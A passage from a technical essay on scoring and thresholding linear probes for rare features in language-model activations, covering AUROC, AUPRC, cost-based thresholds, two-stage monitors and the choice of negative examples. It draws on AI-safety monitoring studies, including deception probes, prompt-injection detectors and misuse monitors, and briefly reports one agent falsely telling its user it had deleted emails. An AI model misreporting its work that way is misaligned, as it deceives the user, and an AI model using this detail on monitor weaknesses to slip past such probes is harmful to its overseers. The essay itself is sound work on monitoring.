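| AUROC | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Precision | 98.8% | 46% | 7.7% |
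| F1 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| MCC | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| AUPRC | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Accuracy usually depends on prevalence, unlike balanced accuracy and AUROC. It stays constant here only because the probe's sensitivity and specificity are equal.

Balanced accuracy gives only 50% to both degenerate probes, the one that never fires and the one that always does, but it hides the number of false detections. It gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity. When a researcher reads all 50,000 features, however, a point of sensitivity amounts to half a correct detection, while a point of specificity amounts to about 500 false ones. Another probe with a sensitivity of 80% and an FPR of 0.1% would find 40 of the 50 active features with about 50 false detections instead of 590. Balanced accuracy falls from 98.8% to 90%, while MCC rises from 0.27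 to 0.60.

F1 ignores true negatives, which is useful when there are many of them. But an F1 of 0.14 could come from a probe with poor precision or one with poor recall, and these need different remedies. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) warns that both F1 and accuracy can look too good on imbalanced data. For F1, this happens when the positive class is common. If 90% of inputs have the feature, a probe that always fires has an F1 of 0.95, although its output carries no information. If the feature is rare, the same probe's F1 is close to zero.

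MCC uses all four outcomes. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, show how it depends on prevalence π and the share of inputs on which the probe fires, β:

MCC = √(π(1 − π) / (β(1 − β))) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, the last factor is 0.98, but the square root reduces the result to 0.27 because the probe fires on 1.28% of tokens when only 0.1% have the feature. A reader who sees only 0.27 can't tell that the probe misses almost no tokens that have the feature. MCC can also change little when precision changes a lot. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) compares two classifiers with the same sensitivity and specificity, one tested on 10 positive and 10 negative examples and the other on 5 positive and 15 negative. Precision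 falls from 0.6 in the first case to 0.33 in the second, but MCC falls only from 0.2 to 0.17.

Any measure that depends on prevalence reflects the test set as well as the probe. Chicco and colleagues point out that the prevalence in a test set is often arbitrary. In medicine, it may depend on how many healthy people the researchers recruited as controls. Probe datasets have the same problem, because whoever builds one decides how many positive examples to include. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the running example's probe has a precision of 98.8%, but that figure is almost useless for predicting how the probe would perform on ordinary text.

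The remedy is to measure sensitivity and false positive rate on the test set, then use Bayes' rule to calculate precision at the prevalence expected in use. This works only if the negative examples in the test set resemble those expected in use, including easily confused ones, such as Italian text for a probe that detects French.

### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Many machine learning papers recommend precision-recall curves over ROC curves for rare classes. In an influential early paper, *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, Davis and Goadrich (2006) argued that ROC curves can make a classifier look better than it is, because with many negative examples, a large change in the number of false positives barely changes the false positive rate. On a cancer detection dataset, two algorithms had similar ROC curves that both looked close to ideal, but their precision-recall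 curves differed clearly and showed a lot of room for improvement.

The running example has the same problem. Widening the layer from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions would reduce false detections per token from about 590 to less than one. AUROC would rise only from 0.9993 to almost exactly 1, while AUPRC would rise from 0.90 to almost 1.

AUROC still ranks the two layers correctly. Davis and Goadrich proved that, on a given dataset, one classifier's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere if and only if the same is true of their precision-recall curves. AUROC and AUPRC can therefore disagree about which classifier is better only if the curves cross. In one of their examples, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, a classifier that ranked over half of the positives very highly had an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514. Another classifier had a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPRC of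 0.038.

Saito and Rehmsmeier found a similar reversal with real tools for finding microRNA genes, which encode small regulatory RNAs. Their test set from a roundworm genome had 111 positive and 13,444 negative examples. The tool with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of 0.054, while another with an AUROC of 0.772 had an AUPRC of 0.106. A random ranking would have an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, about 0.008. Both tools were therefore better than chance, but neither had high precision on average.

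McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, object to the general claim that AUPRC is the better measure for rare classes. They show that the two areas differ mainly in how they weight false positives. Place the threshold at the score of each positive example in turn, and average over those thresholds:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (FPR / share of inputs on which the probe fires)

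The second formula follows from Bayes' rule, because the share of flagged inputs that are false positives equals (1 − prevalence) × FPR divided by the share of all inputs flagged. Dividing by the share flagged gives false positives more weight at high thresholds, where the probe flags few inputs.

Suppose that only two of 1,000 tokens have a feature, and a probe ranks them 2nd and 101st. Moving either one up one place, past a negative token, raises AUROC by 0.0005. Moving the first from 2nd to 1st raises AUPRC by 0.25, while moving the other from 101st to 100th raises it by only 0.0001. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, moving a positive example past the negative one ranked just above it always improves AUROC by the same amount, but improves AUPRC more when the pair is nearer the top of the ranking.

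Whether that preference is desirable depends on the classifier's use, not on how rare the class is. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and only the highest-scoring cases will be followed up, such as when choosing molecules for laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how the classifier will be used. They also recommend it when missed cases are especially harmful, because the mistakes that matter then occur at lower scores.

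They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. In simulations where 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive, selecting models by AUPRC improved results mainly for the first group, and in one version made them worse for the second. The effect was milder on real datasets, and mixed where the groups had similar rates. A developer who used AUPRC to choose a monitor for harmful requests in several languages could have this problem if such requests were much rarer in some languages than in others.

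McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced data, 167 of them without a citation. Papers cited Davis and Goadrich for the claim 144 times, although Davis and Goadrich had argued for looking at precision-recall curves, not for preferring the area under them. A curve shows precision at each level of recall, while the area can be high even when precision is low at the threshold in use. In the running example, an AUPRC of 0.90 is compatible with a precision of 7.7% at that threshold, because precision is much higher at higher thresholds.

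Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, add that areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRCs) are not comparable between test sets with different prevalences. At the same point on a simulated classifier's ROC curve, precision was 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. Subtracting the chance level from AUPRC, or dividing AUPRC by it, did not remove the dependence on prevalence. They suggest measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to a chosen false positive rate, such as 10%, which focuses on high-scoring examples and does not depend on prevalence.

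The objections show that AUPRC should not always replace AUROC, but the full AUROC is still a poor guide to a probe for a very rare feature. Most of the area comes from false positive rates too high to be usable. Even Richardson and colleagues' 10% limit on the false positive rate would allow about 5,000 false detections per token in the running example, so the limit would have to be closer to the prevalence. It would be more informative to compare probes by their recall at the precision the user needs.

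Estimating a precision-recall curve also takes care, particularly with few positive examples. Davis and Goadrich showed that connecting measured points with straight lines is wrong, because precision does not change linearly with recall. In an extreme case with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, their only measured point had 2% recall and perfect precision. Drawing a straight line from it to the point where the classifier flags everything gave an area under the curve of 0.50, while the correct method gave 0.031.

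### When accuracy is a fair measure

Accuracy works well when about half of the inputs contain the feature, as *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving* notes for balanced datasets in general. On an evenly split test set, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and a probe that always gives the same answer scores only 50%. Accuracy on such a test set is therefore a reasonable way to compare layers or training methods, but it doesn't predict precision on ordinary text.

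Accuracy can also be a fair measure for a rare feature if a miss and a false detection are equally harmful and the feature is as common in the test set as in the inputs the probe will see. Accuracy then ranks probes by their total number of errors, which is what the user wants to minimise. By that standard, the silent probe is better than the one in the running example, which produces twelve false detections for every real one.

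## How the threshold trades missed features for false detections

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe in the running example makes 12 errors per thousand tokens, while a probe that never fires makes one. This difference is due only to the threshold. With the same weights and a threshold of 0.84, the probe makes about 0.3 errors per thousand tokens, but it misses almost a quarter of the feature's occurrences. The best threshold depends on how rare the feature is and how much worse a miss is than a false detection.

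### The ROC curve

The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, with one point for each threshold. It starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is above every score and the probe never fires. As the threshold falls, the curve rises towards (1, 1), where the probe always fires. If a probe's scores carry no information about the feature, its curve is the diagonal, because at every threshold it fires on the same share of inputs with and without the feature.

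The slope of the curve shows how much sensitivity a small rise in the false positive rate buys. de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues (2026), in *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection*, note that for continuous scores the slope at threshold t is the likelihood ratio f₁(t)/f₀(t). Here f₁ is the density of scores among inputs with the feature and f₀ the density among inputs without it. If both distributions are normal with variance v and centred on 1 and 0, the ratio at score s is

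f₁(s)/f₀(s) = exp((s − 0.5)/v)

In the running example, v is 50/1,024, or about 0.049. The likelihood ratio is 1 at a score of 0.5 and grows almost eightfold with each 0.1 increase in the score, reaching about 470 at 0.8 and 28,000 at 1.

AUROC, the area under this curve, equals the curve's average height, which is the mean sensitivity over thresholds set at the score of each negative example. Half of these thresholds are below the median negative score, where the probe fires on more than half of the inputs that lack the feature. That is too many false detections to be useful for a rare feature. False positive rates below 1% have only 1% of the weight in the average, so a probe that detected no positives below that rate and all of them above it would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

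If both score distributions are normal with equal variance, AUROC determines the whole curve. The sensitivity at a false positive rate of α is then

Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) + Φ⁻¹(α))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

| AUROC | Sensitivity at 1% FPR | Sensitivity at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6% | 0.9% |
| 0.80 | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
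| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |

Even under these idealized assumptions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 misses half of the feature's occurrences at a false positive rate of 1%. Real probes can do much worse than the formula predicts.

### The threshold that minimises cost

Suppose a miss costs c_miss and a false detection costs c_false, and write π for the prevalence. Among all inputs, those with the feature and a score near s occur in proportion to π f₁(s), and those without it in proportion to (1 − π) f₀(s). Firing at this score incurs a cost of c_false for each input without the feature, while staying silent incurs c_miss for each input with it. Firing is therefore cheaper when

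c_miss · π f₁(s) > c_false · (1 − π) f₀(s)

Rearranging gives the rule: fire when

f₁(s)/f₀(s) > (1 − π)/π × c_false/c_miss

de Paula and colleagues reach the same condition by setting the derivative of the expected cost to zero. On the ROC curve, the best threshold is the point where the slope equals the right-hand side. They also warn that π must be the prevalence in the population where the test will be used, not in the study's sample.

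For the two normal distributions, taking logarithms turns the rule into a formula for the threshold:

t = 0.5 + v × ln((1 − π)/π × c_false/c_miss)

In the running example, π is 0.001, so (1 − π)/π is 999. If the two errors are equally bad, t = 0.5 + 0.049 × ln 999, or about 0.84. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false detection, ln 999 becomes ln 9.99 and t is about 0.61. The original threshold of 0.5 is optimal only if a miss is 999 times as bad.

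| Threshold | Optimal if a miss costs | Sensitivity | FPR | Precision | Detections per token across all 50,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 999 false detections | 98.8% | 1.2% | 8% | 49 correct, 590 false |
| 0.61 | 100 false detections | 96% | 0.28% | 26% | 48 correct, 140 false |
| 0.84 | 1 false detection | 77% | 0.008% | 91% | 38 correct, 4 false |

If a miss and a false detection count as equally bad, the best threshold is the one with the highest accuracy, about 99.97%. That threshold still misses 23% of the feature's occurrences, which could easily be too many for users who care about finding the feature.

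Choosing the wrong row can substantially increase the total harm from errors. If a miss is actually as bad as 100 false detections, the errors per thousand tokens are equivalent to 6.8 false detections at the optimal threshold of 0.61, 13 at 0.50, and 23 at 0.84. For a probe that never fires, the figure would be 100.

A token that scores just above 0.5 is no more likely to have the feature than a token picked at random, which is a chance of one in a thousand, because the likelihood ratio at 0.5 is 1. The 8% precision at this threshold comes from the tokens that score much higher. The chance that a token right at the threshold has the feature rises to about 1% at 0.61 and 50% at 0.84.

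How far the threshold should move also depends on v. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the variance is a quarter as large and the equal-cost threshold is only 0.58. The probe then misses about one occurrence in 12,000 and makes almost no false detections. With 100 active features in 1,024 dimensions, the equal-cost threshold is 1.17, which is above the average score of real occurrences, so the probe misses 71% of them. Raising the threshold can make up for a feature's rarity without missing many occurrences only if the two groups of scores overlap very little.

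A single threshold is the right rule only if the likelihood ratio rises with the score. De Paula and colleagues point out that this holds for normal distributions with equal variance but can fail when the groups differ in spread or shape. For example, if scores with the feature are more widely spread than scores without it, the ratio can rise again at very low scores, and the rule with the lowest expected loss might then report the feature at both extremes. They still expect a single threshold to work best in many applications, because the two groups often differ mainly in their averages.

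### Rules that researchers use

Researchers rarely state what a miss costs. They tend to choose thresholds by other rules, but each rule implies a cost ratio once the prevalence is known. In the running example, the usual rules give very different results:

| Rule | Threshold | Sensitivity | FPR | Precision | Implied cost of a miss, in false detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Youden's index | 0.50 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 8% | 999 |
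| FPR fixed at 1% | 0.51 | 98.6% | 1% | 9% | about 750 |
| FPR fixed at 0.1% | 0.68 | 92% | 0.1% | 48% | about 24 |
| Sensitivity fixed at 90% | 0.72 | 90% | 0.06% | 60% | about 12 |
| Highest F1 | 0.82 | 79% | 0.01% | 89% | 1.4 |
| Highest accuracy | 0.84 | 77% | 0.008% | 91% | 1 |

Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is highest at the threshold where the likelihood ratio is 1, whatever the prevalence. De Paula and colleagues describe it as the most widely used criterion for medical thresholds, but object that it suits only cases where prevalence and costs offset each other. On data from a SARS-CoV-2 antibody test, switching to the cost-minimising threshold cut the estimated cost by up to 63% when false positives and false negatives had different costs.

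Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, used Youden's index to set the threshold for probes that detect arithmetic errors planted in a language model's context. They also tried a "conservative" threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on error-free contexts, and a loose one at 0.7 times the Youden threshold. They set all three using scores from cross-validation, in which a probe scores only examples left out of its training. The conservative threshold was almost the same as Youden's, because the scores for contexts with and without errors barely overlapped. Similarly, in the running example, the threshold that gives a false positive rate of 1% is only 0.01 above Youden's.

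The most accurate threshold depends on how common the feature is in the data used to find it. In the running example, accuracy peaks at a threshold of 0.5 on a validation set where half the examples have the feature. Youden's index is also highest at that threshold. A developer who tunes the threshold on such a set and then runs the probe on ordinary text will get twelve false detections for every correct one.

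The default threshold in logistic regression has the same problem. The classifier outputs a probability and fires when it exceeds 0.5. If half of the training examples had the feature and the probabilities are accurate for that mixture, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1. If only one in a thousand inputs has the feature in use, and misses and false detections are equally bad, the classifier should fire only when its output exceeds 0.999. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, reports recall at the default threshold of 0.5 along with AUROC. That is reasonable for a study that compares how well different representations separate lies from truthful statements. The paper acknowledges that a lie detector in real use would need strict limits on false positives, and leaves that trade-off to later work.

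Fixing the false positive rate requires only negative examples, which are usually plentiful for a rare feature. The developer sorts the negatives by score and sets the threshold so that only the top 1%, or whatever share is tolerable, exceed it. This method does not limit how many occurrences of the feature the probe misses. It also requires enough negatives. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does not report sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate for test sets with fewer than 100 negatives, because a single false detection would exceed the limit.

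Setting the threshold to reach a chosen sensitivity requires positive examples. This rule suits a monitor that must catch nearly every instance of the feature and has a second check to handle the false detections.

When the feature is rare, the threshold with the highest F1 is close to the most accurate one. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, in which outside text is meant to override a model's instructions. It chose each detector's threshold to maximise the average F1 of the two classes on validation data, then used that threshold for every test set. It also measured sensitivity at fixed low false positive rates. The detectors with the best threshold-free scores did not always have the highest sensitivity at those rates.

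### Deception and tool-calling errors

Deception probes show how much AUROC can leave out. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through software tools. The agents worked in simulated everyday apps under pressures such as corrupted files or notices that forbade part of the task. Another language model then compared each agent's report to the user with the record of its actions. One agent used up its query quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads.

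Zhang and colleagues fed transcripts of such runs to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations. The probe that detects outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 Gemini runs that contained such a claim and 295 that did not. They set its thresholds on neutral turns to target a fixed false positive rate per turn. With a target of 1%, the probe caught 7 of the 37 runs. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%.

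If scores were normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.979 would correspond to a sensitivity of about 71% at a 1% false positive rate, not the observed 19%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 37 is about 10% to 34%. A few neutral turns must have scored higher than most of the runs with false claims, which hardly affects AUROC but sharply reduces sensitivity at a strict threshold. The comparison also slightly overstates the probe's performance. Runs averaged 16 turns, and each turn is another chance of a false detection, so more than 1% of honest runs would probably trigger an alarm at the strictest threshold.

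A broader detector, which fired if any of three probes for different kinds of deception fired, had an AUROC of 0.943. It caught 18% of deceptive runs at the 1% setting, 36% at 2% and 74% at 5%. Of the 39 deceptive runs, 37 contained false claims, so these results are little evidence of how well the probes detect concealment or evasive wording.

Other deception studies from 2026 report similar gaps. *Telling FIBS* tested a probe on lies by eight models with hidden goals, setting each model's threshold from its honest answers about goals it did not have. The median AUROC was 0.91, and the probe caught a median of 40% of lies at a 2% false positive rate, close to the 44% that the normal formula predicts. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 had a detection rate of 64% at a threshold certified to keep the false positive rate within 5%. The five probes in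 *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.72 on deceptive examples from outside the training distribution. At a 1% false positive rate, they caught between 2% and 8% of the deception, compared with the 1% that random scores would catch.

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, held sensitivity fixed instead. They gave 18 language models 750 tasks each that required calling a software function with the right arguments. A linear probe read the activation at the last token of each call and predicted whether the call contained a mistake, such as a wrong value or a missing argument. The main results exclude models that got a fifth or more of the calls wrong.

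AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers for most models. But to catch 90% of the mistakes, the probes also had to flag about 34% of correct calls on average in the later layers of models with 70 billion parameters, and between 50% and 60% in models with about 8 billion. The 70-billion-parameter models made mistakes in about 11% of their calls. Out of 100 of those calls, such a probe would catch 10 of the 11 mistakes and flag 30 correct calls. That could be useful if rechecking a call takes little effort, but blocking every flagged call would stop three correct calls for each mistake.

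Yeats and colleagues describe splitting their data into 70% for training and 30% for testing, with no separate data for choosing a threshold. The figures therefore seem to come from the ROC curves of the test data, with the threshold set where sensitivity reached 90%. Each test set had about 225 calls, and for a large model only about 25 of these were mistakes, so two or three low-scoring mistakes determined the threshold. A developer who had to fix the threshold in advance could get quite different rates.

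The rates also varied between models of the same size. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 90% sensitivity came with a false positive rate of 15% to 35%. For Hermes-3, which another developer trained from the same base model to use tools, the rate was 50% to 60%. But the Llama model got nearly half of its calls wrong, mostly by supplying an argument of the wrong type, which may have made detection easier.

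### Weighting different kinds of error

A monitor for misuse may have to treat some false detections as worse than others. Kramár and colleagues built their Gemini probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they most wanted to avoid flagging ordinary chat or coding requests. They were more tolerant of false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a well-known data breach worked.

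They chose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of the error rates on their validation sets:

Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weights are 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the miss rate on attacks, and 2 for the false positive rate on hard benign cases. One percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks.

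According to their list of datasets, they set the threshold using only ordinary short requests and short attacks. In effect, they minimised 50 × FPR + 5 × miss rate, and the weight of 2 mattered only when they scored the finished classifiers on test data. They also deliberately made the test data different. All the ordinary requests in the test set were about coding, and none in the validation set were. Their reported false positive rates are therefore a fairer indication of how a threshold holds up on new traffic than rates measured on the data used to set it.

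Minimising this sum is the same as applying the cost rule with a required likelihood ratio of 50/5, or 10. The weights apply to error rates, not error counts, so they reflect both how bad each error is and how common attacks are. If one request in a thousand is an attack, the weights imply that missing an attack is as bad as about 100 false alarms. In the running example, that gives the middle threshold, 0.61. If only one request in a million is an attack, the same weights make a miss as bad as 100,000 false alarms.

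Kramár and colleagues at first gave misses a weight of 1, which raises the required likelihood ratio to 50, but changed it because the miss rates were extremely high. For their simplest linear probe, the later weighting raised false alarms on ordinary short requests from 0.06% to 1.05% and reduced missed short attacks from 30% to 14%. The weights also influenced which of 100 training runs they kept, so the threshold may not account for the whole change. They also sometimes used hard limits on the false positive rate, but found them confusing because a classifier's result could jump when it crossed the limit.

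### Sending uncertain inputs to a second classifier

A probe with a single threshold classifies every case, including those with scores that are common in both groups. Kramár and colleagues also used two thresholds. A request passes if it scores at or below the lower threshold and counts as an attack if it scores at or above the upper one. Requests in between go to a language model instructed to classify them, and its classification is final.

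The running example shows why sending uncertain tokens to a reviewer can work so well. Suppose that a miss carries a loss of 100, a false detection a loss of 1, and each review a loss of 0.1, and that the reviewer never makes mistakes. Review then has the lowest expected loss when the probability that the feature is present is between 0.1% and 90%. Tokens below that range are best left unflagged, and tokens above it are best flagged without review. The range corresponds to scores between 0.5 and about 0.94, and only 1.2% of tokens fall within it. After review, sensitivity is 98.8% and precision is about 99%, and no single threshold comes near that combination. The total loss per thousand tokens, including the loss from review, falls from 6.8 to 2.4.

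When Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed short requests, it missed 8.6% of the attacks and flagged 14% of the hard benign cases. Such a reviewer can still improve on a probe if it makes fewer errors than the probe on the requests the probe is uncertain about. Sending it more requests eventually makes the results worse, because the probe is more reliable than the reviewer on the extra ones. Kramár and colleagues found such a turning point for each language model they tried.

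The two thresholds need not be equally far from the middle. To find the best pair for a given budget, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every request to the language model. They then return requests to the probe from both ends of the score range, always choosing the end that adds less error for each call saved. If the budget falls between two available settings, a developer can switch between them at random. The setting with the lowest error never requires random switching, which they see as an advantage in a defence against misuse, because an attacker could exploit the randomness by resending a request until it got through.

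In tests, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64% on its own, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.04%. The combination had its lowest error, below that of either classifier alone, when the probe passed about 8% of requests to Flash (an appendix puts the share at about 3%). With an even smaller share, the combination still had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost.

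Kramár and colleagues caution that most of the settings they compared have overlapping confidence intervals, so their ranking of the methods could be wrong. They also produced the curve of cost against error by trying thresholds on the test data, which makes the best point on it look better than it should, though they doubt that this matters with so little to adjust. The cost saving is much more certain than the reduction in error, because a system that sends 8% of requests to the language model avoids 92% of the calls whether or not it makes fewer mistakes.

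## How training examples decide what a probe detects

The training examples determine a probe's direction w, and moving the threshold does not change it. The probe learns whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones, which may not be the feature its builder intended.

### Choosing the negatives

Gurnee and colleagues described the problem in 2023 with a probe for politicians. If the positives are politicians' names and the negatives are random tokens, few negatives name a person, so a probe that only detects people will do well. Using the names of people in other jobs as negatives removes that shortcut, but the probe may then learn to detect politics in general and fire on "The Democratic Party".

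This can easily escape notice. Suppose a politician's name activates three features with perpendicular directions, "person", "politics" and "politician", each with strength 1. When the negatives are random tokens, the difference-of-averages probe is the sum of all three directions. Politicians score 3, random tokens score 0, and the threshold halfway between them is 1.5. With the interference from the running example, this probe misclassifies about one in 22,000 politicians and random tokens, while a probe along the "politician" direction alone misclassifies 1.2%. But the summed probe also fires on about 10% of footballers, who score 1, and 90% of political journalists, who score 2. In an evaluation on only politicians and random tokens, it would still score higher than the "politician" probe, even though it doesn't detect politicians specifically.

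Adding footballers and party names to the negatives doesn't fully solve this. The same weights still separate politicians from both groups if the threshold rises to 2, and political journalists then trigger the probe half the time. Only negatives that combine "person" with "politics" leave "politician" as the one feature that distinguishes the classes.

Hard negatives are negative examples that share a lot with the positives, and easy negatives are unrelated to them. A training set can also have too many hard negatives. Including some Italian text among the negatives makes the French probe from earlier less likely to fire on Italian. But if all the negatives are Italian, the difference of averages becomes the French direction minus the Italian one. Since the two directions have a cosine of 0.3, French tokens score 0.7, Italian tokens −0.7 and English tokens 0. The threshold halfway between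 the two training classes is also 0, so the probe fires on half of all English text.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect compound phrases such as "social security". Their negative examples were word pairs that shared one word with the phrase. Many single neurons separated the phrases from these negatives almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons fired for many unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Summing the activations of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word pair they observed.

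Shortcuts can also come from how the data was collected. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A single autoencoder latent that fires mainly on punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82 on this task. An ordinary logistic probe had learned much the same shortcut, since it was most active on punctuation when run on 2.8 million tokens of general text.

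Probes for prompt injection have had a similar problem. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) points out that in the standard training data, attacks and harmless examples differ in their position in the conversation or in what the agent has just read, and that no harmless example has the attacks' formatting. To fix this, it matches each formatted attack with two negatives. One is a "clean twin" with the same position and tool output but no injection, and the other is a look-alike with the same position and formatting but a harmless request.

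A probe learns what to ignore from matched negatives, but which forms of the feature it recognises depends on how varied the positives are. The same paper adds plain-text versions of the attacks to the positives so that formatting alone does not predict the label. Without them, results were similar overall, but the classifier caught fewer plain-text attacks.

Changing the negatives can change which layer seems best. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests at every layer of two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Performance peaked in the early to middle layers with easy negatives and substantially later with hard negatives. According to the paper, this is consistent with a real concept taking more computation to detect than a surface cue. A developer who used easy negatives to choose the layer could therefore put the probe at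 a layer where the model has not finished computing whether a request is harmful.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) measured the effect of the choice of negatives, though for sentence encoders (networks that turn a sentence into a vector) rather than activation probes. It estimated a language model's uncertainty from the similarity between the model's answers, as computed by an encoder. The average AUROC was 0.679 before further training and 0.650 after training on positive pairs alone. Random negatives, taken from answers to other questions, raised it to 0.705, and hard negatives from the same question raised it to 0.759. Compared with the encoder before further training, random negatives gave about a third of the improvement that hard negatives did.

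### Broader and narrower features

Gurnee and colleagues take high recall with low precision as a sign that a neuron represents a broader feature than the one being probed for, or a mixture of unrelated features. They take low recall with high precision as a sign of a narrower feature. Two neurons in Pythia-6.9B, the largest model they studied, illustrate the difference.

The first neuron was found in a search for passive verbs. It fired on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on some past participles that described nouns. The second neuron was found in a search for verbs in general. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones or on several other grammatical types. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, and Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming that a model divides language in the way people find convenient.

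Some mismatches appear only on text unlike the probing dataset. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to detect athletes in particular sports. When they computed each neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary, they found that most responded to anything associated with the sport, and that the supposed hockey neuron seemed to respond to things related to Canada.

Low recall can also mean that a model splits the feature between several neurons. For example, a model might have separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and other kinds of athlete, but none for athletes in general. Each neuron would detect athletes with high precision but low recall, although together they would cover the category. Normally only one of them would fire for a given athlete, whereas in superposition several neurons fire together for the same feature.

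A neuron that detected titles of academic papers shows how a dataset can hide low precision. Its F1 score was above 0.95, which requires both precision and recall to be above 90%. In the raw counts, however, less than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section headings.

Both figures can be right because the F1 score comes from a dataset in which headings were rare. Suppose that titles and headings each make up 0.5% of all tokens (invented figures), and that the neuron fires on all of both and on nothing else. A dataset of 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 random other tokens would contain about five heading tokens, so the neuron's precision would be 99.5%. In ordinary text, where headings are as common as titles, its precision would be 50%. Adjusting the test result to the natural prevalence with Bayes' rule gives the right answer on average, but the estimate depends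 entirely on those five tokens. A researcher who had thought of headings in advance could have included a thousand of them in the test.

### What class balance changes

A developer also has to decide how many examples of each class to use. Balanced training sets are common, but they alter the probabilities that a logistic probe gives. Logistic regression estimates the log-odds that the feature is present. By Bayes' rule, these are

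ln(P(F = 1 given x) / P(F = 0 given x)) = ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) + ln(π/(1 − π))

where f₁ and f₀ are the densities of the activation x with and without the feature, and π is the prevalence in the training data. The first term depends on the activation. The second is the same for every input and becomes part of the probe's constant b.

In balanced data the second term is zero. At a prevalence of 0.001 it is ln(1/999), or about −6.9. A probe trained on balanced data therefore overstates the log-odds by

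ln((1 − π)/π) = ln 999 ≈ 6.9

on every token, where π now stands for the prevalence in use. In the running example, such a probe gives a token with a score of 0.7 a 98% probability of having the feature. The correct probability is just under 6%.

The remedy is to subtract 6.9 from b. If the training set was unbalanced, the amount to subtract is the value of ln((1 − π)/π) in use minus its value in training. After the correction, the probe gives a probability above 50% only to tokens that score above 0.84, the threshold from the previous section for when both kinds of error are equally bad. The order of the scores does not change, so AUROC and the sensitivity at any fixed false positive rate stay the same. A developer who sets the threshold on separate data from realistic traffic can skip the correction without losing accuracy, but needs to apply it before showing anyone the probabilities.

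Class weights have a similar effect. They multiply the training penalty for errors on one class, so giving positives a weight of 999 is like including each of them 999 times. Gurnee and colleagues note that a higher weight on a rare positive class favours recall over precision. If there is plenty of data and the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, class weights change only the probe's constant term.

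Class weights and resampling can change a probe's direction as well as its boundary. The direction depends most on the examples that the probe gets wrong or nearly wrong, and the class ratio affects which examples those are. Suppose a probe is trained to detect French, and one token in a thousand is Italian. A balanced fit puts its boundary at a score of about 0.5, where 0.9% of non-French tokens are Italian. A fit at the natural prevalence puts its boundary at about 0.84, where 6.5% are. The fit at the natural prevalence should therefore correct more for Italian, even though both fits use the same kinds of text.

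The ratio of positive to negative examples can also affect the probe's direction through regularisation, which penalises large weights to prevent overfitting. The result depends on the size of this penalty relative to the total error on the training examples, and adding or reweighting examples changes that total. Discarding examples does more direct harm because it removes information. A developer who has ten positives and keeps only ten of several thousand negatives to balance the data loses most of the information about what activations look like when the feature is absent.

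### Training with a handful of positives

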